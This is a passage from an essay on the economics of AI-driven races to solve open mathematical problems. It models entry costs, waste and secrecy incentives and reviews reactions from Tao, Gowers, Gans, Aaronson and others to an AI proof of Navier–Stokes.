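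The fall in entry cost probably matters most for the number of racers. A newcomer once needed years to learn a field, but anyone with access to a good model can now try an open problem for a few hundred dollars. In the earlier race between equally able researchers, a prize of 10 attracted five, the right number if a solution is worth 20 to society. The second row shows what happens if AI makes each researcher 100 times faster and entry 100 times cheaper.

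| | Racers who enter | Best number of racers | Value to society when racers choose | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After | about 1,000 | about 10 | 10 | 19.8 |

The solution would have to be worth 200,000 to justify a thousand racers. The table's figures also hold only if the racers' attempts are independent. A thousand people using the same model may all fail for the same reason, and then most of them add even less.

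A company that enters a race now gives up only a few days of computing, although OpenAI did take agents away from the other Millennium problems. For mathematicians, ordinary papers may earn less credit now that a model can produce similar results for a few thousand dollars, so they would give up less by racing. People with access to strong models should therefore enter more often. Those without access also have less to lose, but their chance of winning has probably fallen by more.

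Some of the problems of a race disappear inside a company. OpenAI could divide its agents among different approaches, as Kitcher's laboratory heads can, and it gained nothing if one of its groups beat another. The waste comes from competition between companies and from outsiders who don't know which problems the companies are working on.

### Are good problems running out?

On 3 September, two days before OpenAI's system finished its proof, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He expected little practical benefit from the answer itself, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work. He thought the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it.

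Tao, quoted by Willison, argued more generally that companies are mining the stock of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". As with Barzel's common resource, a company that leaves a problem for later may lose it to another. But Tao also counts a loss that Barzel left out. An unsolved problem can produce new methods and trained mathematicians, and a solution may end that benefit. Suppose a solution is worth 20 to society, the discount rate is 5 percent, and solving the problem ends a benefit of 0.4 a year that would otherwise last indefinitely. The lost benefit is worth 8 today, so solving the problem now gains society 12 instead of 20. If the yearly benefit is more than 1, society does better to leave the problem open, but the first solver gets the same prize either way.

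Tao thinks it has become harder for a field to replace the problems it loses. Mathematicians used to find promising problems by looking just beyond what they could already do. AI has removed many of the differences in difficulty between problems, and nobody can see a clear boundary between what it can and can't solve. Companies make this worse by not publishing their failures. A failed attempt by a strong system is useful evidence that a problem is hard, and others will waste effort repeating it if they never hear about it.

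He also warned that rumours now give mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Suppose a mathematician would solve a problem at a rate of 0.1 a year, while AI companies together take it up at a rate of 0.5 a year and solve it almost immediately once they do. Her chance of being first is about 17 percent. Discussing the idea with colleagues might double her speed, which would raise her chance to 29 percent if no company heard about it. But if the news raised the companies' rate to 2 a year, her chance would fall to 9 percent, so she would be more likely to finish first if she kept the idea to herself.

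In earlier models, researchers often do best by publishing partial results because each step earns credit, but a promising direction usually earns none until it produces a theorem. The rumour would also bring the solution to this particular problem sooner, so secrecy does harm mainly by keeping other people from using the ideas.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026) posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve them as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn it. A company that wants only the answer can skip both the insight and the simplification. More than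 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

The medallists argue persuasively about what the prize was for, but they don't show that AI proofs contain no insight. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about age 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the attempt later helped him understand polynomials. He declined to sign because some mathematicians treat understanding as a means to solving problems and others do the reverse, and he didn't want to call either group wrong.

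### The case for speed

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argued that mathematicians should be celebrating, because they had offered a large prize for the answer instead of paying people to look for it, and had never excluded computers. He added that the search must already have produced most of its benefits because the problem is so old, and that anyone can still try to solve the problem for themselves.

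His point about the prize is strong, because the mathematical community chose what to reward. The claim about old problems is weaker. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the techniques behind the solution in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, so researchers were still finding new methods only five years before the problem was solved. People can keep working on a solved problem, but as Gans acknowledges, they have less incentive to do so.

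In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) defended the October results, though he knew of no direct practical use for any of them. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things, some of practical value. The benefit of speed therefore depends on how soon people, or other AI systems, can understand the proofs. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, went further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He pointed out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and saw machine-checked proofs as more tools of this kind.

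The simple race also gives this side some support. A thousand racers waste half of the solution's value, but society still gains 10, twice as much as before the tools improved. So even a very wasteful race can be better than a slow one without AI. This holds only if most of the value is in the solution itself. That is reasonable to assume for a theorem that other researchers are waiting to use, but doubtful for Navier–Stokes if Tao is right about where its value lay.

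### Changing the prize

If credit for proofs attracts the wrong effort, mathematicians could reward something else. Grant Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes that a new and compelling explanation should earn academic credit similar to what a proof of an open problem has earned. Tao suggested that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight. Either prize would be harder to award than one for a proof, which a computer can check, because people would have to judge the work. The change would also have to affect ordinary careers. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, complains in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists said too little about universities, which have long judged people by the number of papers they publish.
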